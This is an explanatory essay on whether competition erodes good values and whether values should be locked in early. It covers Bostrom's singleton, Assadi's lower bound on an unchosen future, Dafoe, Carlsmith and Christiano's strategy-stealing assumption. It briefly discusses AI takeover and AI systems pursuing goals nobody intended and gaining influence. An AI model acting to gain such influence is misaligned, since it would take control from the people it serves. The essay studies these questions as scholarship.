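# Does competition erode good values, and is that a reason to lock them in early?

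## The argument and the terms it uses

Value erosion is a large and lasting loss of what is worth having, caused by competition rather than a single disaster. When many independent powers compete, whether states, firms, families or pieces of software, the ways of life that gain people, land and wealth fastest take up more and more of the world. If those are not the ways of life worth having, the good ones dwindle, even if nobody wanted that. Some writers conclude that people should settle on good values early, under one decision-making order, before competition determines which values survive. The debate over that conclusion belongs to longtermism, the branch of moral philosophy that studies how present choices affect the very distant future, and it draws heavily on evolutionary theory and economics.

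"Good values" can mean whatever values the reader thinks worth preserving. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, gives consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak as typical examples, but the argument doesn't depend on his list. It only requires that goodness and power be different things, so that gaining more of one can mean losing some of the other.

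### The terms

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* when competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He leaves open whether such a future is good or bad. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody does not count, since the parties chose it, and neither does competition that someone set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market. "Almost no one" refers to the actors who were dominant before the competition began. Assadi explained why in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*), saying that whoever lives in the resulting world will probably find it reasonable, so their approval does not show that anyone chose it.

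The term *value erosion* adds the judgement that Assadi leaves out. The political scientist Allan Dafoe reached the idea in *AI Governance* (2020) by generalising from safety. Developers in a race cut corners on safety because it slows them down, and the same pressure applies to anything else people care about that reduces performance. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. In a later handbook chapter, also called *AI Governance* (2022), Dafoe describes the long-run version, in which unchecked military and economic competition pulls humanity towards whatever is most adaptive and away from what is good.

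A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world government could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not be one, however, if there were independent space colonies within reach.

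*Value lock-in* is an arrangement that makes one set of values govern the future permanently, or for an extremely long time. A singleton does not necessarily involve lock-in, because it could let its inhabitants go on changing their minds, and Bostrom thinks a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. Lock-in can also favour bad values. Dafoe fears that competition itself will eventually produce this kind of lock-in, in which case leaving the choice of values open now would not guarantee that it stays open.

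Value erosion differs from extinction and AI takeover, the two catastrophes that dominate writing about the far future. Extinction leaves nobody to make the future good. An AI takeover leaves powerful agents, but they are not human and pursue their own goals. In an evolutionary future, there may be many capable agents, but none of them chose the outcome. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) sets aside sudden cataclysms ("bangs") to look only at gradual decline ("whimpers"). Dafoe compares the problem to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl and climate change, though no one person's negligence or malice explains them. Carlsmith adds that the problem would survive a complete solution to AI alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), because obedient systems would still serve owners whose values compete.

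The line between extinction risks and risks from competition is a little blurry. Nuclear arsenals and neglected pandemic defences are also failures of coordination, so most extinction risks could be counted as risks from competition. Assadi separates the two by asking how likely an evolutionary future is, assuming no near-term extinction.

### The premises

The argument for fixing good values early has six premises.

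1. Values differ in how fast their holders gain resources.
2. Without a singleton or an equivalent, nothing stops the faster-growing holders from displacing the slower.
3. The fastest-spreading values are not the good ones.
4. The loss is large and lasting.
5. People could fix good values in time.
6. Fixing them has better prospects than leaving the future open.

The first four premises describe a problem and the last two propose a solution, so a reader can accept the first four and still reject the last two. Most of premises 2, 3 and 4 come from Bostrom, and Assadi makes the best short case for premise 5. Neither endorses premise 6 without reservations.

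Premise 1 claims that some values handicap their holders, however good the labour they hire. Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a guard for the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith is confident that human workers will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive against machines, but this doesn't imply that human values will be uncompetitive too, since machines could compete on people's behalf.

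The handicap can be small, as long as it persists. Suppose that holders of good values start with 99 per cent of all resources and grow at 2 per cent a year, while a rival group with the other 1 per cent grows at 3 per cent. After a thousand years the first group holds about half of one per cent of the total, even though nobody has taken anything from them and they are hundreds of millions of times richer than when they began. The numbers are only an illustration, and no real economy could keep growing at those rates for so long.

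Bostrom makes the same point by distinguishing two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps falling. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the winners use up space and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile. That judgement is more convincing on some views of how value grows with resources than on others.

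In Bostrom's account, only an order with no outside competitors, such as a singleton, can stop this selection. A single country could protect good values within its borders by taxing the ruthless and subsidising the rest, but this uses resources, and powers that don't do it would outgrow those that do. The same selection would then operate between powers. The words "or an equivalent" in premise 2 allow for Assadi's two alternatives to world government, which are strong agreements among many powers and a defensive advantage so great that a community can ignore its rivals.

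Premise 3 requires only that some other values spread better than good ones. Selective fitness and moral worth are different properties, as Assadi observes, and it would be strange to assume without further argument that they correlate perfectly. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen has proved fitter, but nobody would call its victory a good thing. The example shows that fitness and worth can diverge, but how far they will diverge in the competition ahead is an empirical question. Bostrom says there is no strong reason either for or against assuming that the default course of evolution is a bad one.

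The loss in premise 4 counts as large if the future falls far short of what was possible, even if it isn't worthless. Assadi offers two mechanisms that could make the loss "lasting". Technology might eventually stop advancing, and the practices that win at that level could then keep winning indefinitely, with no later revolution to upset them. Or competition might change what people want, so that a later generation that managed to halt the competition would choose according to the changed values. The second mechanism is also why premise 5 includes the words "in time".

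Until now, nobody has been able to reliably keep values fixed across many generations. People die, their successors disagree with them, and written instructions don't fully capture what their writers meant. Assadi thinks artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can, might change this. Such systems need not age, could store complicated values with digital error correction, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. He presents this as a possibility, conditional on the systems' goals remaining stable.

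Premise 6 is a comparison, and the writers who take the diagnosis most seriously are cautious about it. Bostrom warns that a singleton might raise the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent, and he treats the question of what to promote now as separate from whether only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi also worries about global tyranny. A badly run state today loses people and ground to better-run neighbours, which limits the damage, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to limit it in this way.

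### The spread of farming

Assadi's historical example is the move from foraging to agriculture. Farming yields more food from a given area of land than foraging does, so farming societies could support larger populations. As those populations grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land and tended to win. Foragers migrated, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Farmers did not obviously live better than foragers. Assadi cites archaeological work by Patricia Lambert and Clark Spencer Larsen, which found that early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased. The popular historian Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake in the history of the human race. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it. Stone-age people had no way to put the question to everyone at once, let alone enforce an answer.

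This is quite a good existence proof. It illustrates a claim related to premise 1, that ways of life differ in how fast they gain land, and also premise 2, since nothing stops the faster ones from spreading. Assadi suggests that foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because farmers could not yet sail there, which is a hint of the "equivalent" in premise 2. Dafoe uses the same transition to answer readers who say that history has, on the whole, been good for humanity. He says that life did not obviously improve after the Neolithic revolution, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have depended on educated, free workers being unusually productive, a condition that could lapse.

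The farming example doesn't fully support the argument, though. First, nobody knows what the foragers wanted. Assadi concedes in the Hear This Idea interview that they left no written accounts explaining their reluctance, and that farming may even have been the better life. He claims only that his account is plausible. Second, farming is a practice, and a forager who started farming to feed a family may have kept caring about the same things, so the example is only indirect evidence about values.

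The farming example is also weak support for premise 4, because the argument describes a permanent loss and later generations more than made up for this one. People were worse nourished for a very long time, but farming societies eventually gave way to industrial ones, and Assadi himself points out that most people alive today are richer, healthier and longer-lived than nearly anyone before them.

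### Replacement and change from within

The foragers who died or fled and the foragers who became farmers stand for two different ways in which values can erode.

In the first, one group replaces another. The holders of good values keep those values, but their number or share shrinks. In the second, the group survives, perhaps with all its land and money, but its values change. Dafoe made the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, saying that pressure from a fitter group either forces the others to adopt its ways or deprives them of their resources. Assadi also separates changes in which actors are dominant from changes in what actors prefer. On the farming case he leans towards replacement, citing genetic evidence from Robert Sokal and colleagues (1991) that farmers themselves spread across Europe.

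The two routes call for different defences. Against replacement, a group can guard its property, join alliances or copy whatever makes its rivals grow. Bostrom discusses this danger under the heading of robbery, which may be open, as in a coup, or carried out through laws that favour one side. But even perfect policing would not prevent the second route. Bostrom says the original values can last only if their holders live on with their preferences unchanged over the eons, or reproduce almost exclusively in ways that pass those preferences on undiluted. If some people abandon the values, an equal number must adopt them. If one per cent of a population abandoned the old values in each generation and nobody returned to them, half would have abandoned them after 69 generations, even with no hostile acts and no difference in growth rates.

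A change in values counts as value erosion here only if competition drives it. Values also change through fashion, accident or honest reflection, and reflection may improve them. Competition drives the change when people adopt new values because these give them an advantage, or when those who adopt them prosper and their children make up more of the next generation. Bostrom notes that a power which expects to lose ground may give up worthwhile activities that use up resources before any rival has overtaken it. To outsiders this looks like an internal change, though the threat of replacement caused it, and it may take a generation or two to tell whether the power's values have changed along with its behaviour.

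### Three positions

The first position, that people should fix good values early, accepts all six premises.

The second is that good values can keep their share without anyone locking them in, which contradicts premise 1. It relies on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that people with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining influence and use that influence for something better. If that is right, good values are not a competitive disadvantage. Some who hold this position also dispute premise 2, because they think a group may be able to defend what it already has using few resources.

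People who hold the third position think values should stay open to competition. They dispute premise 6 and often premise 3. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Earth: A Status Report*, accepts that his descendants will keep competing for a long time and that evolution will change them as the world changes, "including as needed their values".

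## The case for fixing good values early

The case for fixing good values early draws on Bostrom, Assadi, Dafoe and Carlsmith, though none of them goes so far as to argue for lock-in. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" is still the fullest statement of the worry that competition erodes good values. It argues against what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep improving things because it has led from microbes to minds and, more recently, to longer lives and richer societies.

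Bostrom has two objections. The first is that the record of progress might be luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it starts, before any observers evolve. Observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and all of them would look back on an unbroken run of progress. Observers in a universe where progress was almost inevitable would see the same thing, so we can't work out which universe we are in from the fact alone that life on Earth got this far. The second objection, which takes up the rest of the paper, is that even if progress so far was inevitable, it could lead somewhere bad from here.

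### Two bad futures that look like progress

Bostrom describes two futures in which technology and complexity keep advancing while everything worth having disappears. The first involves emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. Researchers learn to separate an emulated mind into parts, such as arithmetic, language and planning, and to connect parts from different minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. An emulation that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module and stops maintaining its own. Later it rents language too, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Some emulations prefer to keep doing these tasks themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

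Competition may eventually leave a world with no conscious beings in it. Most people value a corporation only for what it does for human beings, and they don't think it wrong to erase code. If an economy consisted entirely of things like these, some larger than a human mind and some smaller but none conscious, Bostrom would call it an uninhabited society, however rich it was. He doesn't object to machines as such, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

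This scenario depends on mental parts being interchangeable, and they may not be. A maths module might work only with a particular language module, and both might work only with a particular executive. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom raises this possibility himself and replies only that he sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. That reply is fair, since he is trying to unsettle other people's confidence, but it doesn't establish how likely the scenario is. The scenario also depends on consciousness being dispensable. Carlsmith thinks any mind sophisticated enough to model itself might be conscious, and he treats the question as unresolved.

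In the second future, minds stay conscious but stop enjoying anything. People like jokes, games, dancing, friendship and art because the dispositions behind them were adaptive for their ancestors. Bostrom asks why we should expect those dispositions to stay adaptive. The fittest way of life may be non-stop repetitive labour, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

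### Why play might stop paying

An obvious reply is that humans have always wasted a great deal of time and have still done very well. Bostrom offers two explanations for this, neither very comforting.

One argument is that modern people don't behave as selection favors. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, yet hardly anyone does, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed the same, selection would slowly correct this, through either genes or culture. Bostrom points to the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. Emulations of human minds could speed up this change greatly, because a copy needs no childhood. If they copied themselves freely, population would grow faster than wealth, and average income would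 fall to near subsistence. Even settling space at the speed of light wouldn't prevent this, because the territory within reach grows only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. On this account, the leisure of the past two centuries is temporary, because it depends on a mismatch between what people evolved to want and the traits that now spread.

That can't be the whole explanation, since people were already doing "useless" things in the Pleistocene. Bostrom's other explanation is that these activities display qualities that others can't observe directly. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a reliable sign of health, and peahens evolved to find it attractive. Similarly, people show intelligence by being witty and wealth by throwing lavish parties. These displays are useful because they demand so much that they are hard to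 fake. If future minds also needed to prove their hidden qualities, art and play might survive even fierce competition.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt it. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which emulations wouldn't need to do because they would reproduce by copying. Second, there may be easier kinds of proof. A lender today asks for bank statements and ignores the borrower's Rolex, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify what they found. Third, an extravagant display need not be a good one. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge quantities of their own wealth. Competition might preserve displays like these but not music.

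The point about auditors seems the most serious of these. Allies, employers and customers would still want proof even if mates did not, and display would survive even if the point about potlatches is right. But auditing works only if others can read a mind reliably, and Assadi warns against assuming that future technology will favour transparency over deception. If minds stay opaque, displays that use a lot of resources will still be useful as proof. Bostrom thinks a singleton becomes easier to create if minds become legible, so the technology that would make play unnecessary would also make it easier to protect play by agreement.

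### Why only a singleton could change the outcome

Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and their interest in enjoyable activities *eudaemonic agents*. They use some of their resources to live well, and he assumes for the sake of argument that this makes them less fit than rivals who use everything they have to spread. On that assumption, eudaemonic agents can't solve the problem by setting a good example, because even a small minority of fitness-maximisers would grow at their expense. The only general remedies he sees are to prevent such rivals from appearing or to change which traits increase fitness.

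Copying mistakes in software minds look easy to prevent, since error-correcting codes could make them negligible and a checker could compare each copy with the original before running it. But new kinds of character also emerge as minds mature, learn, install new abilities or join up with others, and nobody can reliably predict the results. Preventing this might mean banning personal experiment and social change. Bostrom says such a "fossilized" world seems undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make thousands of copies of themselves, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would use prevention only as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

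The remaining option is to change which activities are profitable, as every society already does to some extent through its laws and taxes. Banning the outsourcing of mental work would waste resources, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get something done. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where its returns are highest. He doesn't want to eliminate every other kind of agent. Unconscious robots that owned property might reduce the eudaemonic share of the world's resources while increasing the total amount that eudaemonic minds held, which he would consider an improvement. So he thinks a falling share is bad only if it leaves eudaemonic agents with less than they could have had.

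Besides theft and drifting preferences, Bostrom sees a free-rider problem with relying on the market, where people who value good lives would pay for them with their own money. A million people might all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. Nobody then pays for an outcome that all of them would have been glad to fund together.

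Taxes need a collector that rivals can't outgrow, and a singleton could fill that role. In a section titled "Detour", Bostrom argues that even without a singleton, eudaemonic agents would not necessarily die out in a general war over resources. The less efficient of two plant species competing for the same niche usually disappears, but intelligent agents can negotiate. Their alliances would probably include both eudaemonic agents and others. If minds could also prove that they had permanently bound themselves to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe from then on. Since that coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, Bostrom concludes that it would be better to create one directly and avoid the war.

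The detour deserves more weight than he gives it, because it means a world that fails to act early can still end up with good values in the final settlement, although it may lose a great deal on the way.

Bostrom's singleton could be fairly minimal. It could allow novelty because it could still intervene later if something turned dangerous. In a footnote, he considers how it might hold together across space. Every colonising party would carry a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that all descendants must share that desire, and the checks would become stricter as technology improved. A singleton could also delay large-scale settlement until it could do this. The whole problem still comes back each time civilisations from different planets meet, a point Assadi credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden but leaves aside to keep his paper manageable.

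The argument depends on competition leading to futures like these by default. Bostrom says he isn't predicting this, and asks readers only to replace their confidence in progress with "a more agnostic stance".

### Three ways out

Assadi asks what could stop competition from determining the future. He thinks world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each be enough in principle.

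The historical evidence on world government is mixed. Single cells gave rise to animals and then to colonies of animals, and human bands gave rise to cities, empires and a global economy, so a world state might be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world state would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

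It might come about by consent, but existing global bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries it believes are building weapons, but can do little else. It might also come about by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and that a similar acceleration might take a country that already has 15 per cent to something like 95 per cent. But several countries might accelerate together, and a much poorer state may still be able to hold out. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

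Strong multilateral coordination means that independent powers agree to restrain themselves and keep that agreement. Assadi takes a small example from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat moved along one spot a day. They policed the system themselves, with no outside authority. On a larger scale, governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

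Bargains between great powers are harder. A state struggles to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without revealing something that would help an attacker. And if two countries agree to split disputed territory 60 to 40, the stronger one may come back for the rest once it has its 60 per cent. Assadi thinks technology might help with both problems, perhaps through reliable lie detectors or machines that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. But he also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how a joint project could go wrong. Entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that was meant to give false results without expert readers of the code noticing. The winning program would accept an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it never had.

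A strong enough defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. A community might compete as hard as anyone until it was safe, then start living by its own values. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, making them about as secure as anything can be. Assadi doubts that people would give up present consumption for a reward so far away, and is unsure whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

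### A lower bound on an unchosen future

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are absent. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. As an illustration, someone who puts the first probability at 0.7, the second at 0.6 and the third at 0.5 should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21 per cent.

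The second and third figures must be conditional. Distrust that prevented a world government would probably also damage multilateral agreements, so judging each condition in isolation would likely give too low a bound. The figures also assume that humanity survives and stays in charge. Assadi corrects for this by multiplying by the probability of avoiding extinction and AI takeover, and a 10 per cent risk of those would reduce 21 per cent to about 19.

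The result is a lower bound because each condition makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but doesn't guarantee it. A world government, for example, could fail to control competition, or could collapse. If there were a 10 per cent chance of an evolutionary future even when at least one condition held, the total in the example would be 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.1, or about 29 per cent. The bound's weak point is its assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Competition might be too weak to change much, or it might happen to favour what people wanted anyway. If a world with none of the three conditions had only an 80 per cent chance of an evolutionary future, the bound in the example would fall to about 17 per cent.

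Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future. The arithmetic alone doesn't quite establish this. Someone who thinks each condition is 63 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower bound of only 5 per cent, and 63 per cent isn't great confidence. But the probability could be much higher than the lower bound. To rule out an evolutionary future, this person would also need to believe that whichever condition held would prevent one and keep preventing it for an extremely long time, which does take a lot of confidence.

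Whatever the number, it is the chance of an unchosen future, which could be good or bad under Assadi's definition. To get the risk of value erosion from the 21 per cent, one would have to multiply it by the chance that an evolutionary future is much worse than what was possible. If that chance were 50 per cent, the bound would be 10.5 per cent. The other 79 per cent also includes bad futures, because a future designed entirely by a dictator would count as chosen.

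### Dafoe's and Carlsmith's conclusions

Dafoe (2022) gives a recent example of the reasoning that drives value erosion. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for an appearance before the US Congress included the argument that the government should not break up Facebook because doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. Here, the value at stake was market competition, and rivalry with China was the reason for giving some of it up.

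Competition erodes a value only when upholding that value makes it harder to succeed, which often isn't the case. Car makers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it, so competition between them can make cars safer. Dafoe worries that such alignments may not last. Free, educated workers help make a country powerful, for instance, but AI could change that if governments no longer needed their labour and support.

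Dafoe says that value erosion may be easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe because it is slow, but that people may also not pay attention to it until the new values are entrenched. He discusses remedies for great-power competition, including treaties, inspections and international bodies, and warns that a political solution to anarchy between states could centralise too much power.

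Dafoe ends with the early campaigners for international control of nuclear weapons, whose slogan was "One World or None". He says their confident predictions of apocalypse were mistaken, but they may have been right that great-power rivalry and ever more powerful technology can't coexist with human flourishing in the long run. This history should worry anyone who wants a permanent solution early, because a generation of serious people thought the choice was between world control and destruction, and so far the world has had neither. But the failed prediction offers only limited reassurance because, as Bostrom argued about planets, only survivors are around to notice the failure.

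Carlsmith comes closest to the full conclusion. In his 2025 talk he is optimistic about forms of competition that every party regrets, such as arms races, because everyone has a reason to coordinate. He is more worried about growth-only values, which prize expansion and resource use for their own sake. He says nobody can bargain with people who hold these values to slow down, since growth is what they want. He concludes that the best futures would probably require preventing or restraining a good deal of competition, at least where such values are concerned, despite serious risks. He compares this remedy to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. When an audience member said his conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he largely agreed, saying that the world needs the right mix of control and freedom.

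### From limits on competition to lock-in

Targeted limits on competition are much less drastic than permanently fixing values. A defender of early lock-in has to argue that a bad outcome is likely enough to justify the more drastic measure, and explain why narrower agreements wouldn't be enough. Bostrom declines to claim that a bad outcome is that likely, and Assadi's bound doesn't establish it. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government, and powers that agreed to ban growth-only agents could still disagree about almost everything else.

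Even a singleton need not lock in very much. Bostrom's version could change its taxes and subsidies as people learned more about which minds are conscious. But a constitution that reliably protects eudaemonic agents forever would lock in the judgment that conscious, enjoyable lives are worth protecting. That is a small lock-in, so the disagreement is partly about how much more anyone needs to lock in.

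The argument for acting early is that competition might change people's values first, and that emulations could multiply so fast that a late response would achieve nothing. But good agents might still bargain for a place in a later settlement, as in Bostrom's detour. He also suggests a smaller safeguard, a "safety pact", which protects one person's values from drifting without fixing anybody else's. Before making a major change to their own minds, people would give trusted others, or copies of themselves, the power to reverse it if the original person would have rejected the result.

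A defender of early lock-in must also expect the attempt to succeed and to fix the right values. Carlsmith points out that people who campaign for more control imagine the version they favour and may well get a different one. Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much a serious effort would reduce the risk, and he suspects that the reduction would be small. If competition matters so much because leaders have little influence over history, they probably have little influence over whether competition continues. Early lock-in therefore makes sense only if competition is strong enough to ruin the future but weak enough, for some period, for people to stop it.

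## The case that good values can keep their share without being fixed

If people with good values can gain resources as fast as anyone else, nobody has to stop the competition to protect those values. These people would keep roughly the share of resources they started with, and could decide later what to do with it. This view contradicts premise 1, the claim that some values handicap the people who hold them.

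### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano set out the strategy-stealing assumption in a 2019 essay about AI. Suppose that AI systems with goals nobody intended control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 per cent. The assumption is that for every strategy the AI systems could use to gain influence, humans have a comparable strategy that works as well for them. If that is true, humans would still direct about 99 per cent of everything in the very long run. Christiano is talking about *flexible influence*, which its holders can put to whatever use they later choose, as they can with money or energy but not with a cathedral.

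The assumption is plausible because very different aims require the same preparations. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips both need matter, energy and protection from theft. Carlsmith describes the two as doing the same things until the end, when they use their resources differently.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would be guaranteed to win, which is impossible.

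A similar argument works for resources. Imagine a hundred holders with equal resources and the same options, competing for a prize of fixed size. Under standard conditions, this symmetrical game has a strategy that nobody gains by abandoning if everyone else follows it. If all hundred follow it, each can expect 1 per cent of the prize. So if 99 of them follow it, the last one can expect at most 1 per cent whatever it does, which leaves at least 99 per cent for the others. Jessica Taylor published an argument of this kind in 2017, two years before Christiano's essay.

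That proof depends on everyone having the same options and on the prize having a fixed size, and either condition can fail. One reader of Christiano's essay objected that a small hostile group might hide, prepare, and kill everyone else in a single strike. The majority can't copy this, because it can't hide from people who already know where it is, or attack a group it doesn't know exists. Another reader replied that the majority needs only a strategy that does as well, not the same one. That reply reads the assumption correctly, but it doesn't show that such a strategy exists when the two sides start from such different positions. Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption could fail.

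### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) rejects the idea that the future is drifting by default towards cut-throat competition and the end of empathy. He argues that evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such, because anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking over.

This doesn't look much like the history of life, and he offers two explanations. The first is that animals act on drives and habits rather than planning backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiply are those whose drives happen to make them multiply. He sees something similar in human organisations, where those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

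The second explanation is that reproduction copies values badly. Children don't reliably share their parents' values. To last, a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the population it hires from.

Christiano thinks that if future agents, perhaps machines, could plan over long periods and pass on their values accurately, most final goals would then fare equally well under selection, which would favour whoever cared most about the distant future. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own more. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Those who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence for that and let others win today's political fights. He writes that "What natural selection selects for is patience" and counts this among the more solid predictions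 anyone can make about the far future.

The argument also depends on what patient people want, since patient people don't necessarily have good values. Christiano thinks that people are more public-spirited when they consider the far future than next week, that most want their values to improve through reflection, and that few would claim a large part of civilisation's resources for themselves. He guesses that, judged by his own values, a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term preferences would be perhaps a tenth as good as one shaped by his own, but probably not as little as a thousandth. He admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. A tenth of the best outcome is far better than nothing, but still a large loss under premise 4.

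### What economists have proved about survival

Economists have studied a precise version of the claim about patience by asking which investors still have any wealth after a market has run for a very long time. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) show that this depends entirely on investors' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, provided that resources are divided so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. A conference draft from the same year, *The Market Organism*, gives a simple version of the model.

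In the draft, immortal traders exchange a single good, and each period one of several possible states of the world occurs at random. Each trader has a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which measures patience: a trader with β = 0.99 gives a benefit next period 99 per cent of the weight of the same benefit now. Each also has beliefs about how likely the states are. Markets are *complete*, which means that traders can buy a claim that pays out in any possible state. Blume and Easley define a survival index for each trader i:

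survival index of i = log βᵢ − Σ ρ(s) log [ρ(s) / ρᵢ(s)]

Here ρ(s) is the true probability of state s, and ρᵢ(s) is the probability that trader i gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. By the theorem, any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption falls towards zero.

Small differences in patience can lead to large differences in consumption. Suppose two traders have correct beliefs, the same logarithmic preferences and equal initial consumption, but discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. After a thousand periods, the less patient trader consumes about one 25,000th as much as the other. Patience can also make up for mistaken beliefs. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time will drive out one who knows the coin is fair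 but has a discount factor of 0.96.

The index leaves out the payoff function, which describes how much satisfaction a trader gets from each amount of consumption. This gives strategy-stealing some support, because in these markets a difference in tastes alone doesn't ruin anyone. But good values would still lose if their holders were impatient, and in the model someone who spends money relieving suffering this year is as impatient as someone who spends it on parties. The theorem protects good values only if their holders are willing to wait as long as their most patient rivals.

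The assumed conditions are very different from the competition that Bostrom fears. Everyone's property is secure, nobody reproduces, nobody's preferences change, and the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley say their conclusions still hold if the supply grows slowly enough but may fail if it grows too quickly, and the far future that longtermists discuss could involve enormous growth.

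The results also depend on complete markets. Blume and Easley find that when markets are incomplete, payoff functions can matter for survival and the market may no longer select for accurate beliefs. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices*, a later paper, cites numerical examples by Cao (2013) and by Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2014) in which less informed traders survive and may even come to dominate. Real markets are very incomplete for questions about the far future. For example, nobody today can buy a claim that pays out if a particular kind of civilisation exists in the year 3000. The theorems make selection for patience a reasonable hypothesis, but they don't show that it will happen outside the model.

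### Who is patient?

Even a world that rewarded patience might not reward altruism. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that altruists who plan ahead might survive, since they would fight as hard as anyone for resources. But he expects them to remain a minority, because corporations and nation states plan ahead too. He also expects much of today's altruism to disappear, because he thinks it comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and stronger selection might eliminate them. Powerful agents would still cooperate with each other because it benefits them, but concern for animals and others who can offer nothing in return might not last.

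Tomasik also doubts that caring about the very distant future gives anyone much of an advantage over people who are merely strategic. Rich people and companies already influence governments, and he can't see how thinking about the world a million years from now would help to displace them. If advanced AI is the route to lasting power, rich egoists will invest in it too. This objection fits the economists' model quite well. In that model, patient traders gain by putting off consumption, so a company that reinvests all its profits for selfish reasons does as well as an altruist who does the same.

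Egoists may also become more patient, because someone who expects to live for billions of years has a selfish reason to care about events millions of years away. Christiano expects narrowly self-regarding preferences to die out, but Tomasik points out that very long lives would remove the reason to expect this. Tomasik generally distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, and his starting guess is that the balance of power between egoists and altruists in the far future will be about the same as it is among today's elites.

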